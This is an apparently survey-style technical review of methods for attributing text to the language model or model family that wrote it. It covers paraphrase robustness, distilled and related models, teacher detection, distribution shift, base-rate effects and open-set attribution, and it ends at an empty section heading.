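Classifiers identified the source model with 91.4% accuracy from paraphrased responses and 88.9% from responses with their words shuffled. Sun and colleagues concluded from the high accuracy on paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact word choice for identifying a model. Their results don't support that ranking, because they don't show what a classifier relies on when it has the original text. Paraphrases also preserve more than meaning, so the accuracy on them may not come from meaning alone.

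In an example from Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o mini's paraphrase of ChatGPT's answer about loneliness keeps all eleven numbered items in order, with their bold titles and the closing "Remember" sentence. A classifier trained on such paraphrases can use the layout, which was enough for 73.1% accuracy without any words.

Modarres and colleagues prompted the paraphraser to keep every claim and example, the tone, and the broad organization into paragraphs and lists. It evidently did, since paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the behavioral features only from 52.4% to 48.1%, whereas the removals lowered it to 25.6%.

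Research on images shows how this kind of inference can go wrong. Classifiers can tell which of several web-scale collections an image comes from, even after researchers distort the colors or add noise, and some researchers took this as evidence that the collections show different things. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that much of the accuracy came from traces of the images' original resolution, which survive both resizing and the usual distortions. Classifiers could even use these traces on computer-generated patterns that depict nothing. When they grouped the images by content instead, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. Layout could likewise survive paraphrasing and account for much of a classifier's accuracy on text.

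Tests that also remove the layout, such as those on stripped paraphrases (55.9%) and one-paragraph summaries (58.1%), are better evidence about content. Both alterations still preserve the choice of points and much of their order. The summary of the loneliness answer, for example, mentions all eleven suggestions in their original sequence. Habits in choosing and ordering points can recur across prompts. When asked about Brie without special instructions, ChatGPT suggested five cheeses and ended with one general sentence about them. Llama suggested seven, then added three notes on how to substitute them and a closing word of encouragement. A tendency to offer more options and add practical notes would survive most paraphrasing, and it could also help attribute answers on other topics, such as polar bears, for which the names of the cheeses are useless.

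Image captions give similar results. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe the same 10,000 images. A BERT classifier identified the source of about 99.7% of the captions, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 78.4% for people who had studied 50 examples. The classifier's accuracy was still 99.4% when the words were shuffled, 95.6% to 97.9% when the captions were paraphrased, depending on the paraphraser and the prompt, and 92.9% when each caption was reduced to keywords.

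The models describe different things. Gemini's captions average 5.2 basic color words and GPT-4o's average 2.1. Gemini often mentions the camera angle, while Claude often mentions the lighting. But the keywords come from the captions themselves, so they preserve some of each model's vocabulary as well as its choice of what to mention.

The most direct evidence on content comes from fiction. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran et al., 2026) collected stories of about 5,000 words from human authors and five models, all based on the same 10,272 premises. Gemini 3 Flash read each story and answered 304 multiple-choice questions about it. A classifier using only the 257 questions about narrative, such as how often the story jumps in time or what resolves the conflict, told the six sources apart with an F1 of 68.4%, where guessing would give 16.7%. The 39 questions about style gave 60.4%, and all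 304 together gave 77.3%. Gossip or rumor drives the plot in 64% of GPT-5.4's stories, against 44% to 55% for the other sources, and 88% of Gemini's stories have bleak, oppressive settings.

The narrative score may partly reflect wording as well as content, because Gemini had the full text when it answered. The average also includes the human authors, who were the easiest to identify. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi, the F1 was only 55% to 60%. A classifier that counted words in the stories themselves reached 99.5%. Plot choices therefore carry information about the source, but far less than the text as a whole.

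Modarres and colleagues also tested prompts that fix the content in advance. A classifier trained on other prompt collections identified the source of 85% to 95% of responses that explained something, gave advice or told a story, but only 36% of those that rewrote a supplied passage and 39% of those that combined supplied notes. A supplied passage also determines much of the wording, so the drop can't be attributed to content alone. Still, attribution evidently depends on how much the prompt leaves the model to decide.

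These results probably mean that models differ in what they include as well as in how they phrase it. The scores above 90% on paraphrased chat responses make content look more important than it is, because those paraphrases kept much of the layout.

### Why stripping markdown and matching length isn't enough

To keep a reward model from learning the source of each response, a developer could strip the markdown from a preference dataset and keep only pairs of similar length, but most responses would still be identifiable from the remaining text. The chat models were identified with 95.1% accuracy without any formatting or punctuation, and the instruct models with 93.0% accuracy when they wrote one short paragraph. Having a single model paraphrase every response would remove more cues, but a simple classifier could still pick the right source out of eight more than half the time. The reward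 model would also be trained on texts that nobody had compared when the preference labels were made.

Preference pairs also make source cues easier to find, because both responses answer the same prompt. Modarres and colleagues took the semantic features of each response and subtracted their average over all eight models' responses to that prompt. This removes what the responses have in common, which is largely the topic. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8% on original responses, and from 41.9% to 59.4% on stripped paraphrases. With only two responses, whose features are the vectors u and v, subtracting the average from the first leaves

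u − ½(u + v) = ½(u − v),

which is half the difference between them. A reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features, w · u, trains on the same difference, because its Bradley-Terry loss depends only on w · (u − v).

Stripping also works differently before and after training. Removing headings from the responses a reward model scores takes away a cue if the model has already learned to favor them. But if the developer removes headings from the training data, the reward model, like Sun's retrained classifiers, can learn from whatever cues are left.

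## Telling related and distilled models apart

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from distinguishing models made by different companies. Attribution is harder when the candidates are two sizes of one model, two releases in a series, or a model and a copy of it that was trained further. Both responses in a preference pair may come from models this closely related. Companies that suspect a competitor of training on their outputs have a related problem, because they need to recognize their own model's writing patterns in the competitor's responses.

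### Sizes and releases in one family

Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on responses from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. It named the right size for 59.8% of responses, compared with 25% for guessing. They also trained a classifier for each pair, with these accuracies in percent:

| | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 77.0 | 81.2 | 83.4 |
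| 14B | | 63.1 | 85.5 |
| 32B | | | 84.8 |

These figures are well below the 96.1% or more that the same method reached on instruct models from different companies. The difference in size doesn't explain the pattern within the table. Each model is roughly twice as large as the next smaller one, yet 14B and 32B are much harder to separate than the other pairs of neighboring sizes. Something about their training probably matters too.

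Instruction tuning changes a model's writing more than size does. The classifier separated the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B with 96.8% accuracy.

Modarres and colleagues compared more recent relatives, using logistic regression on all four of their feature groups. Guessing would score 50% on each of these pairs:

| Pair | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4 |
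| Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash and its 0731 release | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B (2501) and Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 94.4 |

Belonging to the same family seems to be a poor predictor of how similar two models are. The two Mistral models are the same size and differ only in release, but they are the easiest pair in the table to tell apart. Accuracy on the six Llama pairs ranges from 61.4% to 72.1%. Small differences within that range mean little, because a second set of results for the same pairs differs from the first by up to 2.8 points. Paraphrasing the responses and removing formatting, punctuation and capitals lowers accuracy on the Llama pairs to between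 54.7% and 59.9%.

A classifier with more training data would probably do better on most of these pairs. Qwen3 8B and 14B may be no more alike than Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, which a classifier in Sun's larger experiment told apart with 77.0% accuracy.

Classifiers can tell even closely related models apart by the code they write. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the encoder of CodeT5+, a model pretrained on code, to distinguish GPT-4.1's C programs from GPT-4o's, and it was right 97.56% of the time. Comments were one cue. For example, in a program that only prints a sentence, GPT-4o explained two of the lines in comments, while GPT-4.1 wrote no comments. But when Bisztray and colleagues deleted all comments and retrained a BERT classifier, its accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 91.6%, so most of the evidence was in the code itself.

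Attribution may have been easier than it looks because most test programs probably had close counterparts in the training set. The 4,000 programming tasks came from 300 templates, such as sorting an array of a given size with bubble sort, with about 13 tasks per template, and 80% of the programs were used for training. The result is therefore better evidence of how well attribution works on familiar kinds of programs than on new ones.

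### Fine-tuned variants and sampling settings

To control exactly how much two models differ, Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with LoRA, which learns a correction ΔW to the original weights W. They then generated responses with the weights

W + αΔW,

for eight values of α from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the full correction). The table gives accuracy in percent for the lexical features, averaged over two mathematics datasets and all values of α.

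| | Variant against original model | Variant against next weaker variant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.5 | 56.5 |

Neighboring Llama variants are almost impossible to tell apart, but the variants get easier to distinguish from the original as α grows. This is consistent with the mathematics, because the total variation distance between the first and last model in a chain can be as large as the sum of the distances between neighbors. Several barely detectable changes can therefore add up to a detectable one.

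Changing only the sampling settings has a similarly small effect, as Sun and colleagues showed with Llama 3.1 8B. This is useful for building preference data. If one generator writes both responses in a pair with the same settings, both are draws from one distribution, so no source cue can distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one. A reward model trained on such pairs can't learn to favor one generator over another, but it may still learn to favor length or headings if the annotators did, since individual draws differ in both. If the settings differ and the response from one setting is usually chosen, a weak cue could remain. Sun and colleagues tested only one model, so others may react more strongly to their settings.

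### How students inherit source cues

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Sun and colleagues tested whether the traits of a teacher's writing carry over to its students. They first fine-tuned two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues generated by ChatGPT. A classifier distinguished the two models' responses with 96.5% accuracy before fine-tuning and 59.8% after, when guessing would give 50%.

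Most of the difference between the models had therefore disappeared. Training both models on the same human-written answers might also have made them more alike, so this doesn't prove that they now wrote like ChatGPT in particular.

Their other experiment is more informative about the teacher's role. They fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to UltraChat prompts and another copy on Gemma 2 9B's. A classifier separated the two students with 98.9% accuracy, almost as high as the 99.9% for the teachers. Since the students started out identical, the difference must have come from the teachers' responses.

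A student can still be easy to tell from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues tested three published pairs, again with 50% as the chance level:

| Teacher | Student | Original responses (%) | Paraphrased, then stripped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 74.6 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 77.9 | 62.8 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 99.6 | 83.1 |

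The Llama student is easier to tell from its teacher than any two of the ordinary Llama models are from each other. The score on the Mistral pair may be near-perfect simply because the student often repeated itself. With formatting, punctuation and capitals removed, the behavioral features measure little besides length and repetition, yet they alone separated the pair with 98.4% accuracy. Fully paraphrasing the original responses lowered the accuracy to 73.1%, although the paraphraser was told to keep the length about the same, so it may have removed the repetition.

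### Identifying the teacher

An investigator can identify a student model's teacher if the student resembles that teacher more than it resembles the other candidates, even if the match isn't exact.

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on outputs from five possible teachers: two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. Measures of how similar a student's texts were to each teacher's did little better than guessing. Checking which teacher assigned the highest probability to the student's text also failed. Gemma, for instance, gave especially low probabilities to film-review summaries by its own student. They had more success with grammar, training a logistic regression on common sequences of four parts of speech in the teachers' texts and applying it to the students' texts. It identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the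 time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

Raw probabilities are misleading because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the suspected student. Their method needs the student's token probabilities, so it isn't attribution from text alone. For each candidate teacher, they take texts y that the teacher wrote and compute the average per token of

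log S(y) − log R(y),

where S(y) is the probability under the student and R(y) the probability under the reference. They then pick the teacher with the largest average gain.

Suppose teacher A's texts have an average log-probability per token of −0.9 under the student and −1.3 under the reference, while teacher B's average −0.7 and −0.8. Both the student and the reference assign higher probabilities to B's texts, but the student's gain over the reference is 0.4 for A's texts and only 0.1 for B's, which suggests that A is the more likely teacher.

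Rawat and colleagues tested this method on 19 students they had trained themselves, with four candidate teachers for each. It identified the right teacher for all 19, whereas using the student's raw probabilities did so for only 2. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven publicly released students of that model. But it failed on all seven when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, which seriously limits the method's use for teachers whose reasoning is hidden.

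Ko and colleagues' system, ATLAS, adapts a separate copy of one language model to each candidate family and compares the probabilities the copies assign to a text. To identify a student's teacher from the student's text alone, they subtract the unadapted model's average log-probability per token from each copy's. They then standardize the differences using texts by Mistral and Llama, so that a copy that gives every text a high score has no advantage. They attribute each text to the family with the highest standardized score.

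The test used about 2,000 texts from each of six published student models whose developers name the teacher model. The table gives the percentage of texts attributed to each model family.

| Student's base model | Teacher's family | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GPT | 93.6 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT | 87.3 | 11.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Claude | 5.8 | 92.9 | 1.3 |
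| Qwen3.5 4B | Claude | 23.0 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Gemini | 13.4 | 10.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemini | 30.6 | 6.1 | 63.3 |

The correct family ranks first for all six models. The two students built on Qwen3 8B are the most convincing evidence because they share a base model but match different teachers.

### What a match can prove

Ko and colleagues also applied ATLAS to deployed models with no publicly established teacher. It assigned 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts and 92.2% of Grok-4.7's to GPT, and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM-5.2's to Claude. These shares are about as high as those for models with known teachers, but Ko and colleagues say they don't assume that any of these models learned from the family it resembles. General-purpose language models asked to name an author have also mistaken Kimi K3's texts for Claude's.

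One reason for caution is that ATLAS compares only three families and always ranks one of them first. As a check, Ko and colleagues counted the texts for which no adapted copy did better than the unadapted model. These made up about 70% of the texts by two comparison models with no reported distillation from the three families, but at most 1.5% of the texts by the deployed models. So the deployed models do share something with the candidates. The similarity need not come from distillation, though, because the rate for one of the known GPT students was 30.2%, far higher than for any deployed model.

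The classifier that assigned 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT also could only assign responses to the five models it was trained on. When Sun and colleagues left out each of the six models in turn, the classifiers assigned Claude's and Gemini's responses to ChatGPT most often too. Yet a classifier trained only on Grok and ChatGPT separates them with 97.7% accuracy. The 82.8% result means only that Grok is closer to ChatGPT than to the other four models, and the two may still be quite different. ChatGPT may also have the fewest unusual habits of the five, so that classifiers assign responses to it by default when they lack another model's quirks.

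A resemblance between two models doesn't show which one was trained on the other's output. When Sun and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their classifier, it attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses to Microsoft's Phi-4. When they left out Phi-4, it attributed most of Phi-4's responses to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Phi-4 is plausibly the one trained on another model's output, because its training included a lot of synthetic data, but that information comes from its developers, not from the classifier.

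Shared data is perhaps the hardest rival explanation to rule out. A developer who trains on UltraChat is training on ChatGPT's writing, even if they never sent ChatGPT a prompt. A match with ChatGPT could then correctly identify the source of the model's habits but lead an investigator to conclude, wrongly, that the developer had prompted ChatGPT directly.

Models may also come to write alike without copying each other, for example because their developers reward similar qualities. Desai and colleagues cite several 2026 studies that found such convergence. In one of them, frontier models from different companies shared a dense style that people find harder to read.

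Two models can also resemble each other because both learned from a third. When Rawat and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, their method ranked DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview as its most likely teachers. Their other results suggest that both of these models may have learned from OpenAI's o1, which is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS, so the resemblance could come from o1. They also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS to use as a reference, and they consider the result highly uncertain.

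Comparing a model with a good earlier version, where one exists, helps to discount habits the model already had, but the true teacher may still be missing from the list of candidates. Rawat and colleagues tested this case by removing the real teacher from the list. They required the top candidate to lead the runner-up by a minimum margin before it could be named as the teacher. Their method wrongly named a teacher for none of the 19 students when they had set the margin using other students of the same teacher, but for 5 of the 19 when they had set it without them.

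Rawat and colleagues' strongest real case is QwQ-32B. Its preview version appeared in November 2024, DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and the final version in March. Compared with the preview, the final version had moved clearly closer to DeepSeek-R1 than to any other candidate. The dates and the match are both consistent with training on R1's outputs, but they treat this as a possibility, since the test can't show whether Qwen's developers collected those outputs themselves or got them through someone else's dataset.

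## Checking whether attribution holds for new topics, languages and model versions

A held-out score such as 97% measures accuracy on texts much like the training texts. The same models wrote both sets, with the same settings and in response to prompts from the same collection. A classifier can reach that score with cues that work only under those conditions. If one model often writes "officials said" in news articles, that cue won't help identify its recipes, and the model's next version may drop the phrase. A difference between a classifier's training texts and the texts it later classifies is called a distribution shift. To measure its effect, researchers change the prompts, the language or the models and test the classifier without retraining it.

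### New prompts and new kinds of text

The most favorable evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who collected responses from their four instruct models to prompts from four datasets. LmsysChat and WildChat contain conversations with real users, UltraChat is mostly synthetic dialogue, and Cosmopedia contains prompts for generating synthetic training data. The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset and tested each one on all four datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25%.

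| Tested on | Trained on Cosmopedia | Trained on WildChat | Trained on UltraChat | Trained on LmsysChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | 99.8 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| WildChat | 94.9 | 95.7 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| UltraChat | 95.7 | 95.1 | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| LmsysChat | 88.3 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 91.8 |

Within each row, training on a different dataset lowers accuracy by at most 3.7 points. The choice of test set matters more. The classifier trained on LmsysChat did better on Cosmopedia (97.2%) than on new LmsysChat responses (91.8%), so some prompts bring out more of a model's habits than others.

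Modarres and colleagues found a somewhat larger drop in accuracy with eight models. They trained on three of their four prompt sets and tested on the fourth. Accuracy averaged 75.5%, compared with 81.4% when every set contributed training data. Two of the four sets are samples from the same source, so a classifier tested on one had trained on the other. Accuracy was 84.2% and 81.4% on those two sets, but 68.6% and 67.9% on the others.

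A change of genre can lower accuracy far more. *OpenTuringBench* (2025) includes a test on essays for classifiers trained on news articles. When Ko and colleagues ran this test with the benchmark's seven models, the accuracy of Sun's method fell from 89.9% to 41.1%. Guessing would score 14.3%. Raising the models' sampling temperature while still testing on news articles lowered accuracy to 70.2%. So a change of temperature can weaken the cues that separate different models, even though a classifier can barely tell one model's temperature settings apart.

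### New versions of known models

Developers replace their models every few months, and retraining a classifier each time is expensive. Ko and colleagues built the benchmark MAABench to measure how new versions and new domains affect attribution, separately and together. It contains texts from four versions of each of five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). Classifiers train only on the oldest version in each family, such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and must assign texts by later versions, up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to the right family.

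The training texts are news articles, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. The new domains are patent abstracts and Stack Exchange questions. All texts are continuous prose of 90 to 220 words. For the new domains, Ko and colleagues changed the system prompt to tell the model to write as a patent specialist or a forum member. The domain test therefore changes the instructions as well as the subject.

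Sun's fine-tuned encoder scored 99.6% under the training conditions, 95.0% on new domains, 72.0% on new versions and 65.3% when both changed. Guessing would score 20%. Three other ways of training the same encoder did no better on new versions, scoring 70.2% to 71.1%. Increasing the training texts per family from 10,000 to about 30,000 raised the accuracy of Sun's method on new versions by only five points.

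### How ATLAS compares families

Ko and colleagues blame the training objective. An encoder that learns to name the source can rely on whatever separates the five training models most easily, even if later versions lack it. Their own system, ATLAS, learns how each family writes and never trains on the question of which family wrote a text. It works as follows:

1. Ko and colleagues freeze a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5 7B, and give each family k a LoRA correction, B_k A. The families share the matrix A, but each has its own B_k and its own learned vector, which goes in front of the text. All these additions together amount to 0.33% of the model.
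2. They train each family's copy to predict the next token in that family's texts.
3. To attribute a new text, they run it through all five copies. The copy for family k gives token t a log-probability ℓ_k,t, based on the tokens before it.
4. They compare these values token by token, average the results, and name the family with the highest average.

The score of family k on token t is

r_k,t = exp( −(1/T) Σ max(ℓ_j,t − ℓ_k,t, 0) ),

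where the sum runs over the rival families j. A rival that gave the token a lower probability than k adds nothing to the sum. The score is therefore 1 if k gave the token the highest probability, and it approaches 0 as rivals do better. This limit on the score is called clipping. The constant T makes the penalty milder as it grows, and ATLAS uses the values 1, 2, 4 and 8. The final score R_k is the average of r_k,t over all tokens and all four values of T.

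This invented example has two families, three tokens and T = 1. With only one rival, a family's score on a token is its probability divided by the rival's, capped at 1.

| Token | Probability under A | Probability under B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.00048 for A and 0.00192 for B. Ordinary likelihood therefore favors B by a factor of four, entirely because of the third token, which might be an odd surname that is weak evidence of who wrote the text. The clipped score favors A, which predicted the other two tokens much better. Averaging over all four values of T gives 0.75 for A and 0.69 for B. In a text of n tokens, no single token can change a family's average by more than 1/n.

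The next table gives percent accuracy on MAABench. Sniffer, which trains a small classifier on statistics from four unadapted language models, was the best method of its kind.

| Method | Training conditions | New domains | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sniffer | 76.0 | 64.5 | 52.0 | 47.6 |
| Sun's fine-tuned encoder | 99.6 | 95.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| ATLAS | 99.7 | 98.0 | 84.3 | 74.3 |

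ATLAS also reached 95.7% on the essays in *OpenTuringBench*. With 10,000 training texts per family, ATLAS scored 78.2% on new versions without clipping and 82.8% with it, compared with 66.0% for Sun's encoder. Most of the gain came from modeling each family's writing rather than from clipping. This fits the explanation about the training objective, but the scores don't show which cues misled the encoder.

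*kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares likelihoods, but without training a copy for each candidate. It stores short contexts from each generator's texts, along with the token that followed each one. When a similar context appears in a new text, the method uses the stored tokens to adjust the predictions of one fixed language model. Closed-set accuracy averaged 84%.

ATLAS's remaining errors lean toward Claude. It assigned 32.5% of the texts by newer Gemini versions to Claude, and 52.5% when the domain was new as well. For newer GPT versions, the figures were 13.7% and 24.2%. Claude's recall stayed above 92%, but an investigator who saw only that figure would trust a "Claude" label far too much. Each family contributed the same number of texts, so when both version and domain were new, at most 57% of the texts that ATLAS labeled as Claude's can have been Claude's.

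Accuracy also fell from one release to the next within a family, so a classifier's test score gradually goes out of date.

### New languages

Attribution works about as well in Chinese and Persian as in English if the classifier trains on responses in that language. Modarres and colleagues translated their prompts and collected new responses from the same eight models. Using word and character features, the classifier identified the source of 83.8% of the Chinese responses and 87.0% of the Persian ones, compared with 80.1% of the English ones.

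Those features can't carry over to a language with other words or another script, so the cross-language tests excluded them. The table shows accuracy in percent for the semantic features (the numbers from an embedding model). Guessing would score 12.5%.

| Trained on | Tested on English | Chinese | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.0 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 68.5 | 39.4 |
| Persian | 16.8 | 24.4 | 69.6 |

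These figures underestimate how many source cues remain when the language changes. When Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average features of all eight models' responses to the same prompt, accuracy across languages rose to between 44.8% and 59.5%. A new language apparently shifts every model's features in the same direction, which causes classification errors even though many differences between the models remain. The correction requires a response from every candidate model to the same prompt, so it can't be applied to a single text on its own.

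Training on several languages helps. La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, tested classifiers on news articles in 18 languages, written by seven older models and human journalists. The best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.93 after training on all 18 languages, compared with 0.125 for guessing. After training on a single language, the best F1 across all 18 was 0.43 for English, 0.56 for Spanish and 0.68 for Russian. A mixture of those three gave 0.72 with the same total number of training texts. The drop from 0.93 is partly due to the amount of training text, because the classifiers trained on all 18 languages had about 18 times as much.

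On unfamiliar languages, the classifiers also tended to attribute too many texts to a single model. Those trained on English chose Meta's OPT too often, and those trained on Russian chose a model called Eagle.

One result suggests that a new language may reduce attribution accuracy less than a new genre. For *MultiGhostBench*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had five models write 928 books in six languages, averaging 59,000 words each. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on Italian books. Its F1 was 0.96 on new Italian books of the same genres and 0.98 on Spanish ones, but only 0.68 on Italian books of other genres.

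The benchmark's design offers a simpler explanation. In the training data, all of DeepSeek's books were literature and fiction, while all of Gemini Pro's included history and biography. In the test on new genres, the two models' genres were swapped. A classifier that had partly learned to recognize fiction instead of DeepSeek would do badly on that test but well on Spanish books, where the original pairing of models and genres still held. The F1 of 0.98 may therefore overstate how well source cues transfer between languages. It is also based on a test set of only 60 Spanish books across all genres.

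### Constrained tasks and short texts

Attribution is hard when a prompt supplies most of the content, but the difficulty varies widely between models. Modarres and colleagues found low averages on two such tasks, rewriting a passage and combining supplied notes. Yet the classifier recognized 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's rewritten passages and all of its combined notes, compared with 12.5% and 15% for GPT-4.1. Claude's style may persist more when the content is supplied, or the classifier may have assigned most doubtful texts to Claude, which would also raise Claude's recall. There were only 40 responses per model for each task.

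ATLAS has the same weakness. It scored 41.9% on texts in which a model had revised or continued a person's writing. Sun's encoder scored 28.6% on these texts, and guessing would score 14.3%.

Longer texts provide more evidence. In *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, Radvand and Duenyas (2025) proved that the rates of false alarms and misses in their statistical tests shrink exponentially as a text gets longer. For example, if an error rate fell from 10% at 100 words to 1% at 200, the same pace would bring it to 0.1% at 300. The tests use a candidate model's own probabilities, or estimates of them from sampling the model. A trained classifier has no such guarantee, and the accuracy of Sun's classifiers levelled off after 256 tokens.

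A longer text also can't make up for a misleading cue. Greco and colleagues' encoder read each book in pieces of 512 tokens and averaged its predictions. If it mistook fiction for DeepSeek's style in one piece, it would probably make the same mistake in the next hundred. The F1 on new genres was only 0.68, even though the Italian books averaged about 50,000 words.

### What a verdict on one text means

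Even without any shift, a positive verdict is less reliable when the suspected model is rare, as with the 22 models from Chatbot Arena. Suppose that the model wrote 2% of 10,000 texts, and that a classifier flags 97% of its texts and 1% of the others. The classifier would flag 194 texts by the model and 98 by other sources, so about a third of its positive verdicts would be wrong.

| | Suspected model wrote it | Another source wrote it | Total |
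|---|---|---|---|
| Positive verdict | 194 | 98 | 292 |
| Negative verdict | 6 | 9,702 | 9,708 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 292 positive verdicts, 194 are right, or about 66%. In general, if the model wrote a share π of the texts, the classifier catches a share s of them, and its false alarm rate is f, a positive verdict is right with probability

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

When few of the texts come from the target model, the share of positive verdicts that are right depends largely on the false alarm rate. If a rival's new version raised that rate from 1% to 10%, the classifier would produce 980 false alarms instead of 98 on 9,800 texts from other models, and only 17% of its positive verdicts would be right.

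A classifier's probabilities need a similar correction. Most classifiers train on equally many texts from each candidate, so they calculate probabilities as if all candidates were equally common. The logistic regression in the earlier invented example gave 84.7% to A, 8.6% to B and 6.7% to C. Suppose that A actually wrote 2% of the texts and B and C wrote 49% each. Multiplying each probability by that candidate's share of the texts and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 18% for A, 46% for B and 36% for C, which makes B the most likely source instead of A.

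Estimating how many texts a model wrote is easier than deciding which ones. The expected share of positive verdicts is πs + (1 − π)f, so an auditor who knows s and f can solve for π:

π = (share of positive verdicts − f) / (s − f).

In the example, the estimate is (0.0292 − 0.01) / (0.97 − 0.01) = 2%, which is the correct share even though a third of the positive verdicts are wrong. But the estimate is only reliable if the error rates were measured on texts like those being audited. If the real false alarm rate were 10% and the auditor still assumed 1%, the estimate would be 11%.

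### When the true source is not on the list

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows how the classifier behaves on every source in the data. Auditors can't know this in open-set attribution, so they usually have the classifier abstain unless its top probability exceeds a threshold.

Softmax probabilities are a poor measure of how well a text matches a candidate, because they depend only on the differences between the candidates' scores. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give the leading candidate 97.6%, and so do scores of −5, −9 and −10. A text that matches one candidate badly and the others even worse can therefore get the same high probability as a good match.

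*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) used 27 image generators, training a classifier on 17 at a time and treating the other ten as unknown. The threshold was set so that the classifier would wrongly reject 5% of the images from known generators. It rejected unknown generators far more reliably when they were unrelated to the known ones. Fine-tuned versions of SDXL were especially hard to reject when other members of the family were in the training data, and the classifier mostly accepted Midjourney 6 as a known generator when it had trained on Midjourney 7. But it also confidently mislabeled images from DALL·E 3 and Grok-2, so the errors aren't limited to relatives of known generators.

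Text classifiers have similar trouble, and more training data can make it worse. Greco and colleagues left out one generator at a time and chose a confidence threshold for each method. With more training books, XLM-RoBERTa did worse on this test in Italian, Chinese and English, possibly because it became too confident about texts by generators left out of its training data. A simpler classifier based on short runs of characters and words improved with more books and did best in five of the six languages.

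ATLAS could abstain when none of its adapted copies predicts a text better than the original model does. In the earlier check with three candidate families, it would have abstained on most texts by two unlisted models, but on almost none by DeepSeek, Kimi, Grok and other widely used models that were also unlisted.

Some tests of unseen generators don't measure attribution. The one in *OpenTuringBench* checks only whether the classifier labels the new generator's texts as machine-written rather than human, so the classifier can pass even if it names the wrong model.

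An investigator who suspects one model can test whether the text is typical of that model, without needing a list of other candidates. Radvand and Duenyas designed such a test, which distinguishes a known model from an unknown source and limits the false alarm rate. Their guarantee holds only if the unknown source is statistically distinguishable from the suspected model, so it is of little help when the source is a close copy of that model.

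## Asking a general-purpose language model who wrote a text

Almost every method so far needs example texts from each candidate. An investigator without examples could instead ask a frontier model which model wrote a response, since frontier models were presumably trained on a lot of text by other models.

Asking a general-purpose language model who wrote a text didn't work in 2025. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to pick the source of texts of about 100 or 500 words from a list of ten models. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would score 10%. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of those texts. Even if naming any model from the right company had counted as correct, at most about 42% of the answers on those texts could have been right.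 In one explanation, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the source on the mistaken grounds that it hadn't been released yet.

### Naming the lab without a candidate list

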